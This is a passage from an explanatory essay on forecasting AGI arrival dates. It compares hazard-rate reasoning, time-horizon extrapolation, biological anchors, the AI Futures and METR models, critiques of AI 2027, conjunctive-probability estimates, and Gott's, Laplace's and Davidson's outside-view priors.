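A slowdown changes the shape of a distribution as well as its centre. The log-normal from the table, with a 25th percentile of 4 years, a median of 8 and a 90th percentile of 30, can serve as a forecast for steady growth. If compute growth drops from 200% to 50% a year after four years, and progress slows in proportion to 37% of its former speed, the 25th percentile stays at 4 years, but the median moves to about 15 and the 90th percentile to about 74. The hazard falls by nearly two-thirds when growth slows.

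### When two peaks are reasonable

If the hazard rate falls over time, the distribution has one peak and a longer tail. It has a second peak only if there is a separate route to AGI that takes longer to succeed.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that present methods will succeed, with a median wait of 3 years and an 80% interval from about 2 to 5. The other 60% goes to some new method, with a median of 20 years and an 80% interval from 9 to 43. If each route follows a log-normal, the combined density falls to about 1.8% a year between the seventh and eighth years, then rises to a second peak of 2.4% around the fourteenth. The first peak is much higher, at 14%. If the interval for the new method runs from about 6 to 72 years instead, the second peak disappears.

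Two peaks are therefore reasonable only for someone with a fairly definite idea of when the slower route would succeed, and few people can claim to have one for a method nobody has invented. Even the drop after the first peak should usually be gradual, because nobody knows exactly when chips or electricity will run short, and researchers take years to exploit what they already have.

### Could new methods keep the hazard up?

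Todd himself gives one reason to doubt that the hazard will collapse. Whenever one source of progress has seemed exhausted, researchers have found another, which in recent years has happened every year or two. In 2024, for example, they moved from ever-larger training runs on text to training models to reason. But he expects this pattern to continue as long as computing power and research talent keep rising, and a slowdown would make that condition less likely to hold.

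Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* offers a reply that depends less on continued growth. About five years passed between the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and ChatGPT. Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. If someone invented a better method in 2030, a leading company could use it to train models on an enormous scale almost at once. He thinks there is at least a 25% chance that an advance as large as the language model or deep learning will come within three to five years.

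The disagreement is about whether the hazard depends on the growth of computing power or on its level. If AGI needs some unknown amount of compute, fast growth matters most, because each tripling covers a new range of amounts that might be enough. If it needs an idea, the level matters more, because more compute lets researchers run more experiments each year, and the level will be far higher in 2035 than today even if growth slows. Both are probably true to some degree, which suggests that the hazard declines after 2030 but does not collapse.

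More money could also postpone the slowdown. Todd points out that AI companies earning trillions of dollars could pay two or three times as much for electricity and finance many more chip factories. A commenter under Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* doubts that this would delay the slowdown much, because each further step in scaling costs exponentially more. The commenter expects it around 2028–2034 even if AI is a great commercial success.

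Todd's rough probabilities fit a gentle decline in the annual chance of transformative AI, given that it hasn't yet arrived, better than a collapse. He gives 40% to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the first period runs to the end of 2029, the annual chance is about 15% until then and about 11% from 2030 to 2035. If it ends a year earlier, the annual chance drops from about 20% to 9%. He warns that his figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next, which is enough to erase the decline or make it much steeper.

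## How much width do forecasting models produce?

A forecaster with a model of AI progress can calculate a distribution over arrival dates instead of picking one directly. They state how unsure they are about each input, such as the speed of progress, and the model converts this into uncertainty about the date.

The simplest model of this kind extends the trend in time horizons. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, then

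waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required time horizon ÷ present time horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. In early 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at a 50% success rate at about 12 hours. Suppose the doubling time stays between the recent four months and the older seven, and automating software engineering takes a horizon between one work-month (167 hours) and ten work-years (20,000 hours).

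| Required horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | Wait at 4 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 3.8 | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| One work-year | 7.4 | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
| Ten work-years | 10.7 | 3.6 years | 6.2 years |

These inputs give a date between mid-2027 and mid-2032. The range is narrow because the wait depends on the logarithm of the required task length. Requiring ten work-years instead of one work-month makes the task 120 times as long, but at a given doubling time it makes the wait less than three times as long.

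Forecasters' stated distributions are far wider. Lifland's 90th percentile for the Automated Coder is 44 years away. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, it would double 75 times in 44 years and end up billions of times longer than the age of the universe, which is longer than anyone thinks automating software engineering requires. Most of his late tail must therefore come from doubt about the model itself. The trend might slow or stop, or AI systems that succeed on long test tasks might still be unable to replace engineers.

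### Biological anchors

Older models were based on the brain instead of test results. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train transformative AI. Her anchors ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, roughly 10^24 operations, to the computation of every nervous system in evolutionary history, roughly 10^41. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, based on training a neural network about as powerful as the brain, and assigned a 10% chance that none of the anchors was enough.

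To turn operations into dates, Cotra projected how much computation the largest training run could use. She assumed that spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Together these trends double effective computation about 1.3 times a year, so it grows tenfold in about 2.6 years. Once spending can grow only as fast as GDP, tenfold growth takes about four years.

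The 17 orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest anchors therefore correspond to 43 years at the faster pace and 67 at the slower one. Her median was around 2050.

The width in years depends as much on assumed growth as on uncertainty about the brain. Spending has since grown, and algorithms have improved, faster than Cotra assumed. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it increases tenfold every 1.7 years and covers the same 17 orders of magnitude in only 28 years, even with no progress in algorithms.

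### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also uses an estimate of the computation required, but in its first version the forecasters derived that estimate from time horizons. They chose the horizon an Automated Coder would need, then estimated how much "effective compute" (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would produce it. The rest of the model projects how fast effective compute grows, accounting for slowing growth in chips and staff, the compute researchers need for experiments, and the speed-up they get from AI assistance.

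A program then draws a value for each uncertain parameter from a range the forecasters have set, simulates the years ahead and records when the Automated Coder arrives. The dates from many such runs form the arrival distribution. With this method, called Monte Carlo simulation, the spread of dates reflects only the uncertainty that the forecasters have included in the inputs, and they say that only some of the ranges are based on data.

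One parameter can change the forecast more than most of the others can. If each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, growth is "superexponential", or faster than exponential. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing the parameter for this effect could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That is a range of 21 years, compared with five years across the whole table of time-horizon calculations.

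The forecasters have looked for measures that depend less on this choice. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added AI company revenue and coding uplift as alternative ways to set the required effective compute. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The forecasters prefer uplift and offer a three-parameter version that readers can check by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part due to AI, doubles at a steady pace.

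Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The evidence on the size of the present uplift is weak. A METR study estimated an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, which is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other two values unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027.

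The lowest of these uplift estimates gives a date close to his published 90th percentile, April 2030. He therefore leaves only a 10% probability for all slower outcomes, including a break in the trend. Lifland and Halstead allow for dates decades later.

The three anchors gave similar arrival dates, which the forecasters take as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the anchors change how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs but share the same projections of how fast effective compute grows. If those projections are wrong, all three dates will be wrong.

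### What the forecasters change by hand

Each forecaster weights the three anchors and then adjusts the result by judgement. In adjusting the December 2025 version, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder only a year and a half later, but his 90th percentile 23 years later, from 2062 to 2085. He did this mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, but also for a possible shortage of training data.

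Kokotajlo moved his median a year later, from 2029 to 2030, and widened the distribution in both directions. He put 9% on dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and 6% on there still being no AGI in 2050. He felt intuitively that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly went with the model.

Lifland's unadjusted 90th percentile of 2062 shows that a simulation can produce a long tail on its own if some of its runs combine slow growth with hard requirements. Kwa's simpler model for METR shows how to lose that tail. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and forecasts the date at which AI automates 99% of AI research and development. Its central equation is

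S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, S′ its rate of improvement, L the number of human researchers and C the available compute. The share of tasks that AI has automated, f, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Researchers concentrate on the tasks that are left, so automating half the work doubles their effect and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

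The median date in Kwa's model is mid-2032, and most of the simulated runs reach 99% automation by the early to mid-2030s. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. But every run uses the same projected growth in compute and staff, so the spread leaves out two of the main reasons to expect a long wait. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact dates. A forecaster using the model would still need to estimate how likely progress is to stall, and that estimate would determine most of the tail.

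### When inputs move together

A simulation also has to specify whether its inputs are correlated. Suppose the wait is a doubling time multiplied by a number of doublings, its median is three years, and each input is log-normal with an 80% interval from half to twice its median. If the inputs are independent, the 80% interval for the wait is 1.1 to 8 years, because a long doubling time is often partly offset by a small number of doublings. If they are perfectly correlated, the interval widens to 0.75 to 12 years. The median is three years in both cases.

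METR's model draws most of its inputs independently. Kwa finds that a date after 2036 requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. If they shared a cause, such as AI research being harder than it looks, the chance of both could be as high as 10%. The late tail would then be up to ten times as heavy, even with no more uncertainty in any single input.

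Links between inputs can also narrow the distribution. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth in the time horizon with steady exponential growth, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later. But he doubted that he should keep the other parameters fixed, because a different view of the trend would change what he thinks a given time horizon means, and so which horizon he would require. If slower growth goes with a lower requirement, the two effects partly offset each other. The AI Futures Model links some inputs, such as the rates at which AI improves at coding and at choosing research directions.

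### Early arrivals from an uncertain rate

Uncertainty about the speed of AI progress can put probability on very early dates that nobody has argued for. A reader raised this problem with the forecast published alongside *AI 2027*, which predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do a researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. One version first estimated when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and then how fast the time horizon would be doubling at that point. The forecasters used a log-normal distribution for the doubling time at each stage. The figures below are derived from the 10th and 90th percentiles of those distributions.

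| Doubling time | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | Chance of less than a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.5 months | 4.7 months | 5.4 months | 9 months | 0.1% |
| Once AI matches the best experts on RE-Bench | 0.5 months | 3.0 months | 8.0 months | 18 months | 22% |

The mean doubling time is longer in the second row, so progress is slower on average. But the 10th percentile doubling time is one-fifth as long, and in more than 20% of the runs the time horizon doubles in under a month. The next step in the model, from tasks of about 2.5 hours to tasks of about 100 hours, takes 5.3 doublings, which is less than three months at half a month each.

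The reader first blamed the log-normal and proposed replacing it with an inverse Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance. The inverse Gaussian describes how long a randomly drifting quantity takes to reach a threshold. Lifland replied that the two curves looked very similar when he had an AI model plot them. The inverse Gaussian that matches the second row also has almost the same percentiles as the log-normal, with a 10th percentile of 0.44 months and a 90th of 18.7 months.

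The reader then objected, more persuasively, that the width of the second distribution drives the early arrivals, whichever family of distributions the forecasters use. The reader compared this to adding noise to a stock market model and concluding that some companies are about to become enormously valuable. The early dates would be legitimate if the forecasters thought there was a 10% chance of half-month doublings. But if they only meant that they didn't know the doubling time, they had accidentally made a strong claim about fast progress. The reader said that trimming the fastest cases would make them trust the model more and be more inclined to expect a superhuman coder before 2030.

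### A curve that removes uncertainty

The choice of curve can also hide uncertainty, as a physicist who writes as titotal showed in titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The forecasters gave about 40% of their probability to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

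T × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

The total never exceeds 10T, however large n is. If T is 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting length or the length a superhuman coder needs. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon in the program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026.

The superexponential curve greatly reduces the effect of a large disagreement between the forecasters. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a ten-year horizon, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. This 80-fold difference shifts the arrival date by about 28 months on a steady exponential with 4.5-month doublings, but by less than eight months on the superexponential curve. The first version of the model also treated the 10% reduction as certain, although the result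 depends heavily on it.

titotal then drew six curves that could each fit METR's data if a forecaster had a plausible reason for discounting some of the points. The data came from only 11 AI models.

| Assumption about the time horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The superexponential from *AI 2027*, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
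| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of these curves. They show that the choice of curve matters more than the uncertainty in the parameters of any one of them. The middle of 2026 has since passed without a superhuman coder, which counts against the first two rows, but the other four still range from 2027 to never.

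Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the criticisms and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They dropped one argument for the superexponential and agreed that a graph they had publicised didn't represent their model. Lifland had already made the 10% reduction uncertain in an updated version. Its medians were 2029 and 2030, but it still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

They argued that a model may include things the data can't confirm. They thought going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks, so growth should accelerate at long horizons. A plain exponential also requires an assumption about this. They also defended adjusting the inputs by intuition, and called their model the least bad one available.

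Both sides have a point, and a forecaster can account for both by spreading probability over several curves. The critique is a good reason to reject the narrow result of any one curve, but not to ignore the fast ones. If a forecaster gives 15% to growth levelling off, their 90th percentile depends entirely on how long they think the plateau would last, which can't be estimated from any of the fitted curves.

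### Ten conditions multiplied together

Some forecasters break the event into necessary steps instead of simulating growth. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten. Its milestone is demanding because it requires AI and robots that do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour and are already deployed at scale. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

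| Condition | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent good, cheap robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
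| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product of the ten estimates is 0.4%. Only the third looks extreme, and their geometric mean is about 58%. If all ten were 80%, the product would be 11%, and if all were 90%, it would be 35%. A forecaster who is modestly too pessimistic at every step can therefore produce a final probability that is too low by a factor of nearly a hundred.

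The ten steps also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose AI is equally likely to be fairly easy, in which case each step has a 90% chance of success, or hard, in which case each has a 25% chance. Each step then has an average chance of 57.5%, and multiplying ten of those together gives a 0.4% chance that all ten succeed. The true chance is 17%, because there is a 50% chance that AI is fairly easy, and in that case all ten steps succeed 35% of the time.

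Correct conditional probabilities would capture this. In the example, the first step has a 57.5% chance of success, the second has 76% if the first succeeds, and the fourth has 89% if the first three succeed, because each success is evidence that we are in the easy world. People who estimate a long list of steps find it hard to raise the later probabilities enough.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate this objection. They cite the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by assigning 50% to each of six stages and multiplying. They say they avoided his error by imagining each step in a world already on course for AGI. Their 46% for chips and electricity, for instance, is substantially higher as a result, although they think such a world has a greater risk of war and regulation. They also applied the method to 2100 and got 41%, so the framework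 doesn't always produce a tiny probability.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* calls the list needlessly conjunctive, meaning that it requires separate successes where one could make up for the lack of another. For example, if researchers found very efficient algorithms, AI would be cheap to run on existing chips and the world would need fewer new factories. The commenter compares the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers is above its average by requiring each number to be above its own average. This gives 1 in 32, but the correct answer is one half. One of the paper's two writers replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, not separate ones.

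That answer is correct about the arithmetic but only partly deals with the objection. Conditional probabilities account for links between the listed steps, but a world that misses one condition and makes up for it elsewhere still counts as a failure. The estimate for running costs does allow for algorithms much more efficient than the brain, as the commenter later acknowledged, so the dispute over that step is mostly about whether its 16% probability is right.

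Another reader questioned the last five conditions, which together give a 62% chance of derailment. The reader argued that if the first five steps have all succeeded by 2043, no war or pandemic can have prevented them, and little time is left for a later one to matter. The reply was that derailments happen earlier and stop the first five steps from succeeding. In that case, the probabilities of those steps must assume no derailment, or the calculation counts the same risk twice. Removing the last five conditions raises the forecast from 0.4% to 1.1%, so correcting this error alone would still leave it far below the 10–45% given by the judges of the contest the paper entered.

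Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also deny that 0.4% is an especially confident forecast. They compare the future to a weighted die with many sides. Someone who doesn't know how a 20-sided die is weighted should give each side about a 5% chance, not 50%. They then list 20 ways for transformative AGI to fail to arrive by 2043 and two ways for it to arrive, which suggests a neutral starting point of 9%. But they concede that a list with the numbers reversed would suggest 91%. Unlike a die, the future can be divided into as many scenarios as the forecaster likes, so counting scenarios cannot show whether 0.4% is cautious or overconfident.

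## What does the time already spent without success imply?

Simulations and lists of conditions depend on many judgements about how AI develops. A much simpler forecast uses only the fact that people have been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success. In that year, a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". A forecaster can use two rules of probability to turn the 70 years since then into an arrival distribution, which is about as pure an outside view as possible.

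### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the simpler rule in 1993. It assumes that the present is a random moment in the whole life of the effort, from its start to its success. If the effort lasts T years in total and n have passed, the fraction n/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait exceeds m more years only if T is greater than n + m, which means that this fraction is below n/(n + m). The chance of that is n/(n + m) itself, so

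P(wait longer than m years) = n ÷ (n + m)

With n = 70, the median wait is 70 years, which puts the median date at 2096. There is a 25% chance of arrival within 23 years and a 25% chance that it takes more than 210. The 80% interval runs from about 8 to 630 years. Its upper end is 81 times its lower end, a larger ratio than in any stated forecast compared earlier. The chance of AGI within ten years is 12.5%.

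The median date moves later as failures accumulate. If AGI has not arrived by 2036, n will be 80 and the median will be 2116, 20 years later than it is now. A forecaster who knows this in advance is still consistent, because the chance of success before 2036 exactly balances the later median. The rule now gives an 87.5% chance of reaching 2036 without AGI, and in that case the chance of arrival after 2096 would be 57%. Multiplying the two gives 50%, which is the chance the rule now gives for arrival after 2096.

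The mean wait is infinite. The chance of waiting more than 70 years is 1/2, more than 140 years 1/3, and more than 210 years 1/4. The mean is therefore at least 70 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), and that sum grows without limit.

Elapsed time is a poor guide when other information is available. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. It will probably stand for much more than another month, because most buildings do. Similarly, people had reason to think AGI would be hard before they had spent a year working on it, and Gott's rule doesn't account for that.

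### Laplace's rule and its general form

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for a run of failures. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, p, and suppose that at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m failures is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives

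P(no success in the next m trials) = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 1 + m)

This is almost the same as Gott's rule after 70 years. Davidson applied it to the 64 years up to the end of 2020 and got a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

He rejects that result because the rule is absurdly optimistic at the start. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

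Replacing the 1 in the formula with a number b fixes the problem:

P(no success in the next m trials) = (b + n) ÷ (b + n + m)

The number b represents how hard the goal looked at the start. Choosing a value for b is equivalent to assuming b failures and one success before the first real trial. The chance that the first trial succeeds is 1/(b + 1), and the median number of trials needed, as seen from the start, is b. Setting b = 0 gives Gott's rule. The figures below are calculated from the formula.

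| b | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI within ten years of 2026 | Median wait from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not meaningful | 12.5% | 70 years |
| 1 | 50% | 12.3% | 71 years |
| 99 | 1% | 5.6% | 169 years |
| 299 | 0.33% | 2.6% | 369 years |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1,069 years |

Past failure lowers the estimated chance of success less if the goal looked harder at the start. With b = 1, 70 years of failure cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72. With b = 299, they cut it only from 1/300 to 1/370, because 70 years without success should not surprise someone who expected the work to take centuries. People who say that AGI can't be near because researchers have failed so far are therefore relying mostly on something other than those failures. Davidson concludes that anyone who uses this kind of reasoning to put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have thought AGI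 extremely hard before research began.

### How hard did AGI look at the start?

Davidson calls 1/(b + 1) the first-trial probability and estimates it from four analogies. He calls the resulting forecast a semi-informative prior because it uses some common sense about ambitious research but no information about how AI works.

| Analogy | First-trial probability for one year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
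| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a cautious estimate and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Eleven successes, with a median of 75 years to completion |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Higher values would predict too many breakthroughs per decade |
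| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Perhaps two in history, with an adjustment for faster progress today |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | The share of unsolved conjectures that mathematicians settle each year |

Davidson considers the first analogy the most informative, although the list of eleven successes leaves out fields that failed. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

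He settles on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. The central estimate implies a 14% chance of success in the first 50 years of research and 25% in the first 100. Given the failures up to 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%, with a range from 1.5% to 8.9%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the method, mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%. Entering that figure into the formula would give about 15% by 2036 instead of 4.2%.

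The forecaster also has to decide how quickly failure should change their mind. In the formula above, one imaginary success accompanies the b imaginary failures. Davidson lets the number of these "virtual successes", v, vary. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the yearly chance after n failures is

1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 years pass without success. The yearly chance falls to 1/1100 if v is 0.1, to 1/200 if v is 1, and to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson finds the first drop far too large and the last too small, and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 only slightly, from 4.2% to 3.6%, but raises the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort from 3% to 12%.

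The median wait under Gott's rule depends heavily on the start date. It is 26 years if counting starts in 2000, around when a large project could first afford as much computing power as a brain has. It is 376 years if counting starts in 1650, when philosophers began trying to express rational thought in symbols. The start date matters much less to Davidson's estimate. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, his chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.8% for a start in 2000 and 2.3% for a start in 1650.

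Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers the chance by 2036 to 0.22%. But that treats a Bronze Age year as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance goes back to about 3%.

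### Years, researchers or computing power?

A forecaster who counts calendar years assumes that a year of work by a handful of people in the 1950s was as likely to succeed as a year of work by today's whole industry. The forecaster could instead use total work done to measure how far along the effort is. Gott's forecast depends more on this choice between calendar time and total work than on anything else.

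Suppose cumulative effort on AI grows by 20% a year. Under Gott's rule, the chance of waiting more than m years is the cumulative effort so far divided by the cumulative effort m years from now, or 1/1.2^m. The median wait is the time cumulative effort takes to double, which is 3.8 years instead of 70.

| Clock | Median wait | 80% interval | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years since 1956 | 70 years | 8 to 630 years | Infinite |
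| Cumulative effort, growing 4.3% a year | 16 years | 2.5 to 55 years | 24 years |
| Cumulative effort, growing 11% a year | 6.6 years | 1 to 22 years | 9.6 years |
| Cumulative effort, growing 20% a year | 3.8 years | 0.6 to 13 years | 5.5 years |

Measuring the time without success by effort instead of calendar years changes the distribution's shape as well as its centre. If effort grows at a constant percentage rate, the hazard rate is constant and the distribution is exponential. The mean is then finite, and the ratio between the ends of the 80% interval is 22, compared with 81 when measured by calendar years. The long tail returns if growth stops. At 20% annual growth, the latest year contains a sixth of all the effort so far, so the effort since 1956 equals six years at the present pace. If yearly effort then stayed level, the median wait would be 6 years and the 90th percentile 54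 years.

The effort clock's median of under four years is not convincing by itself, because the same rule would have failed badly in the past. In 1957, after one year of research, the calendar clock would have given a 1 in 70 chance that AGI would still not exist in 2026. The effort clock would have given a chance of about 3 in a million, assuming cumulative effort has grown by 20% a year since then. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two clocks should now favour the calendar clock by roughly 4,000 to 1.

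The effort clock is more credible when it starts from a low first-trial probability. In Davidson's version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He uses percentages because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the work required. Counting each researcher-year as a trial would put nearly all the probability into a period of about 20 years while the field is growing exponentially.

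He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at the ordinary rate gets the same forecast as before. American research as a whole grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year in the two decades before his report. At that rate, each calendar year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years of trials. The 64 years to 2020 count as 159 trials and the next 16 years as 40, so the chance by 2036 is 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, double the figure from counting calendar years.

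The third clock is the computation in the largest training run to date, and each 1% increase counts as a trial. To compare it with research, Davidson uses an OpenAI finding that better algorithms cut the computation needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. The total number of researcher-years roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He also tries first-trial probabilities based on his colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power and on Cotra's estimate for evolution.

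The table gives his probabilities of AGI by 2036. The last column combines the high first-trial probability with a late start date, which is around 2000 for the first two clocks.

| Clock | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The computation clock gives the highest figures because Davidson expected computation to become 100 times cheaper by 2036 and spending on training to rise as well. Using this clock therefore makes the estimate depend on growth forecasts, which an outside view was supposed to avoid.

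### Combining the versions

Davidson averages the versions instead of choosing one. He gives each an initial weight, then reduces the weight of those that made AGI by 2020 likely. If one version had given a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 and another 25%, equal initial weights would become two to one in favour of the first. This reweighting mostly affects optimistic versions. With equal initial weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, it lowers the weight on 1/10 from a third to 7% and the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

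He also gives some weight to AGI being impossible. The lack of success so far raises that weight too, but only slightly if AGI looked hard from the start. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, an initial weight of 20% rises to 23% by 2020.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start | None | 15% | 80% |
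| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson chose the weights by intuition. Epoch AI puts the median of the central forecast after 2100 and its 10th percentile around 2044, which is still later than Ord's median of 2038.

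### Objections to the method

It is strange to treat 1957 as a trial with the same chance of success as any other year, because nobody could have built AGI then. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it matters little for today's forecast. He tested versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements. In these, the yearly chance starts near zero and exceeds the simple version's after 25 to 50 years. If the chance of success in the first 100 years is held fixed, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% in the simple version to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred.

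This reply works only if we have no idea how many achievements are still missing. If we knew that three independent achievements were missing in 2020, and each had Laplace's 20% chance of arriving by 2036, the chance of getting all three by then would be 0.8%. Davidson deliberately leaves out knowledge about how many are missing, but people who disagree about AGI usually argue about that number.

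The unclear length of a trial is less of a problem. A forecaster can set the first-trial probability by choosing the chance of success over a fixed period, such as 10% in the first 20 years. Switching from year-long to month-long trials then lowers each trial's chance of success but increases the number of trials, so the forecast hardly changes.

Another worry is that the formula could make almost anything look likely, including turning lead into gold. Davidson answers that the formula would need different inputs for alchemy, because alchemy has a much longer record of failure, hardly anyone works on it today, and there was more reason to suspect it was impossible. Humans, by contrast, show that general intelligence is possible.

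A single figure such as 8% also cannot show how little anyone knows. People give a coin a 50% chance of heads whether they know it is fair or know nothing about it. The range from 1% to 18% conveys some of this ignorance, and so does the number of virtual successes. Two forecasters can both start at 1/100 and, after the same century of failure, end up at 1/200 and 1/110 because the second was surer of the starting estimate.

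The final average hides the disagreement between versions. This makes no difference to someone who chooses the option with the best expected result. But a planner who most wants to avoid serious regret would need to see the versions separately, because a single credible version in which AGI is likely soon might be enough reason to prepare for it.

The most serious objection to Davidson's framework is that it leaves out the progress people can see in AI systems. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how many researchers and how much computation the field uses, and that AGI has not arrived. He accepts that the evidence from visible progress may matter more than anything in his framework, and offers his result as a starting point for people to adjust. He also says that extrapolation is usually the better method when someone can measure how far a project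 has come and how fast it is moving.

### The prior after 2026

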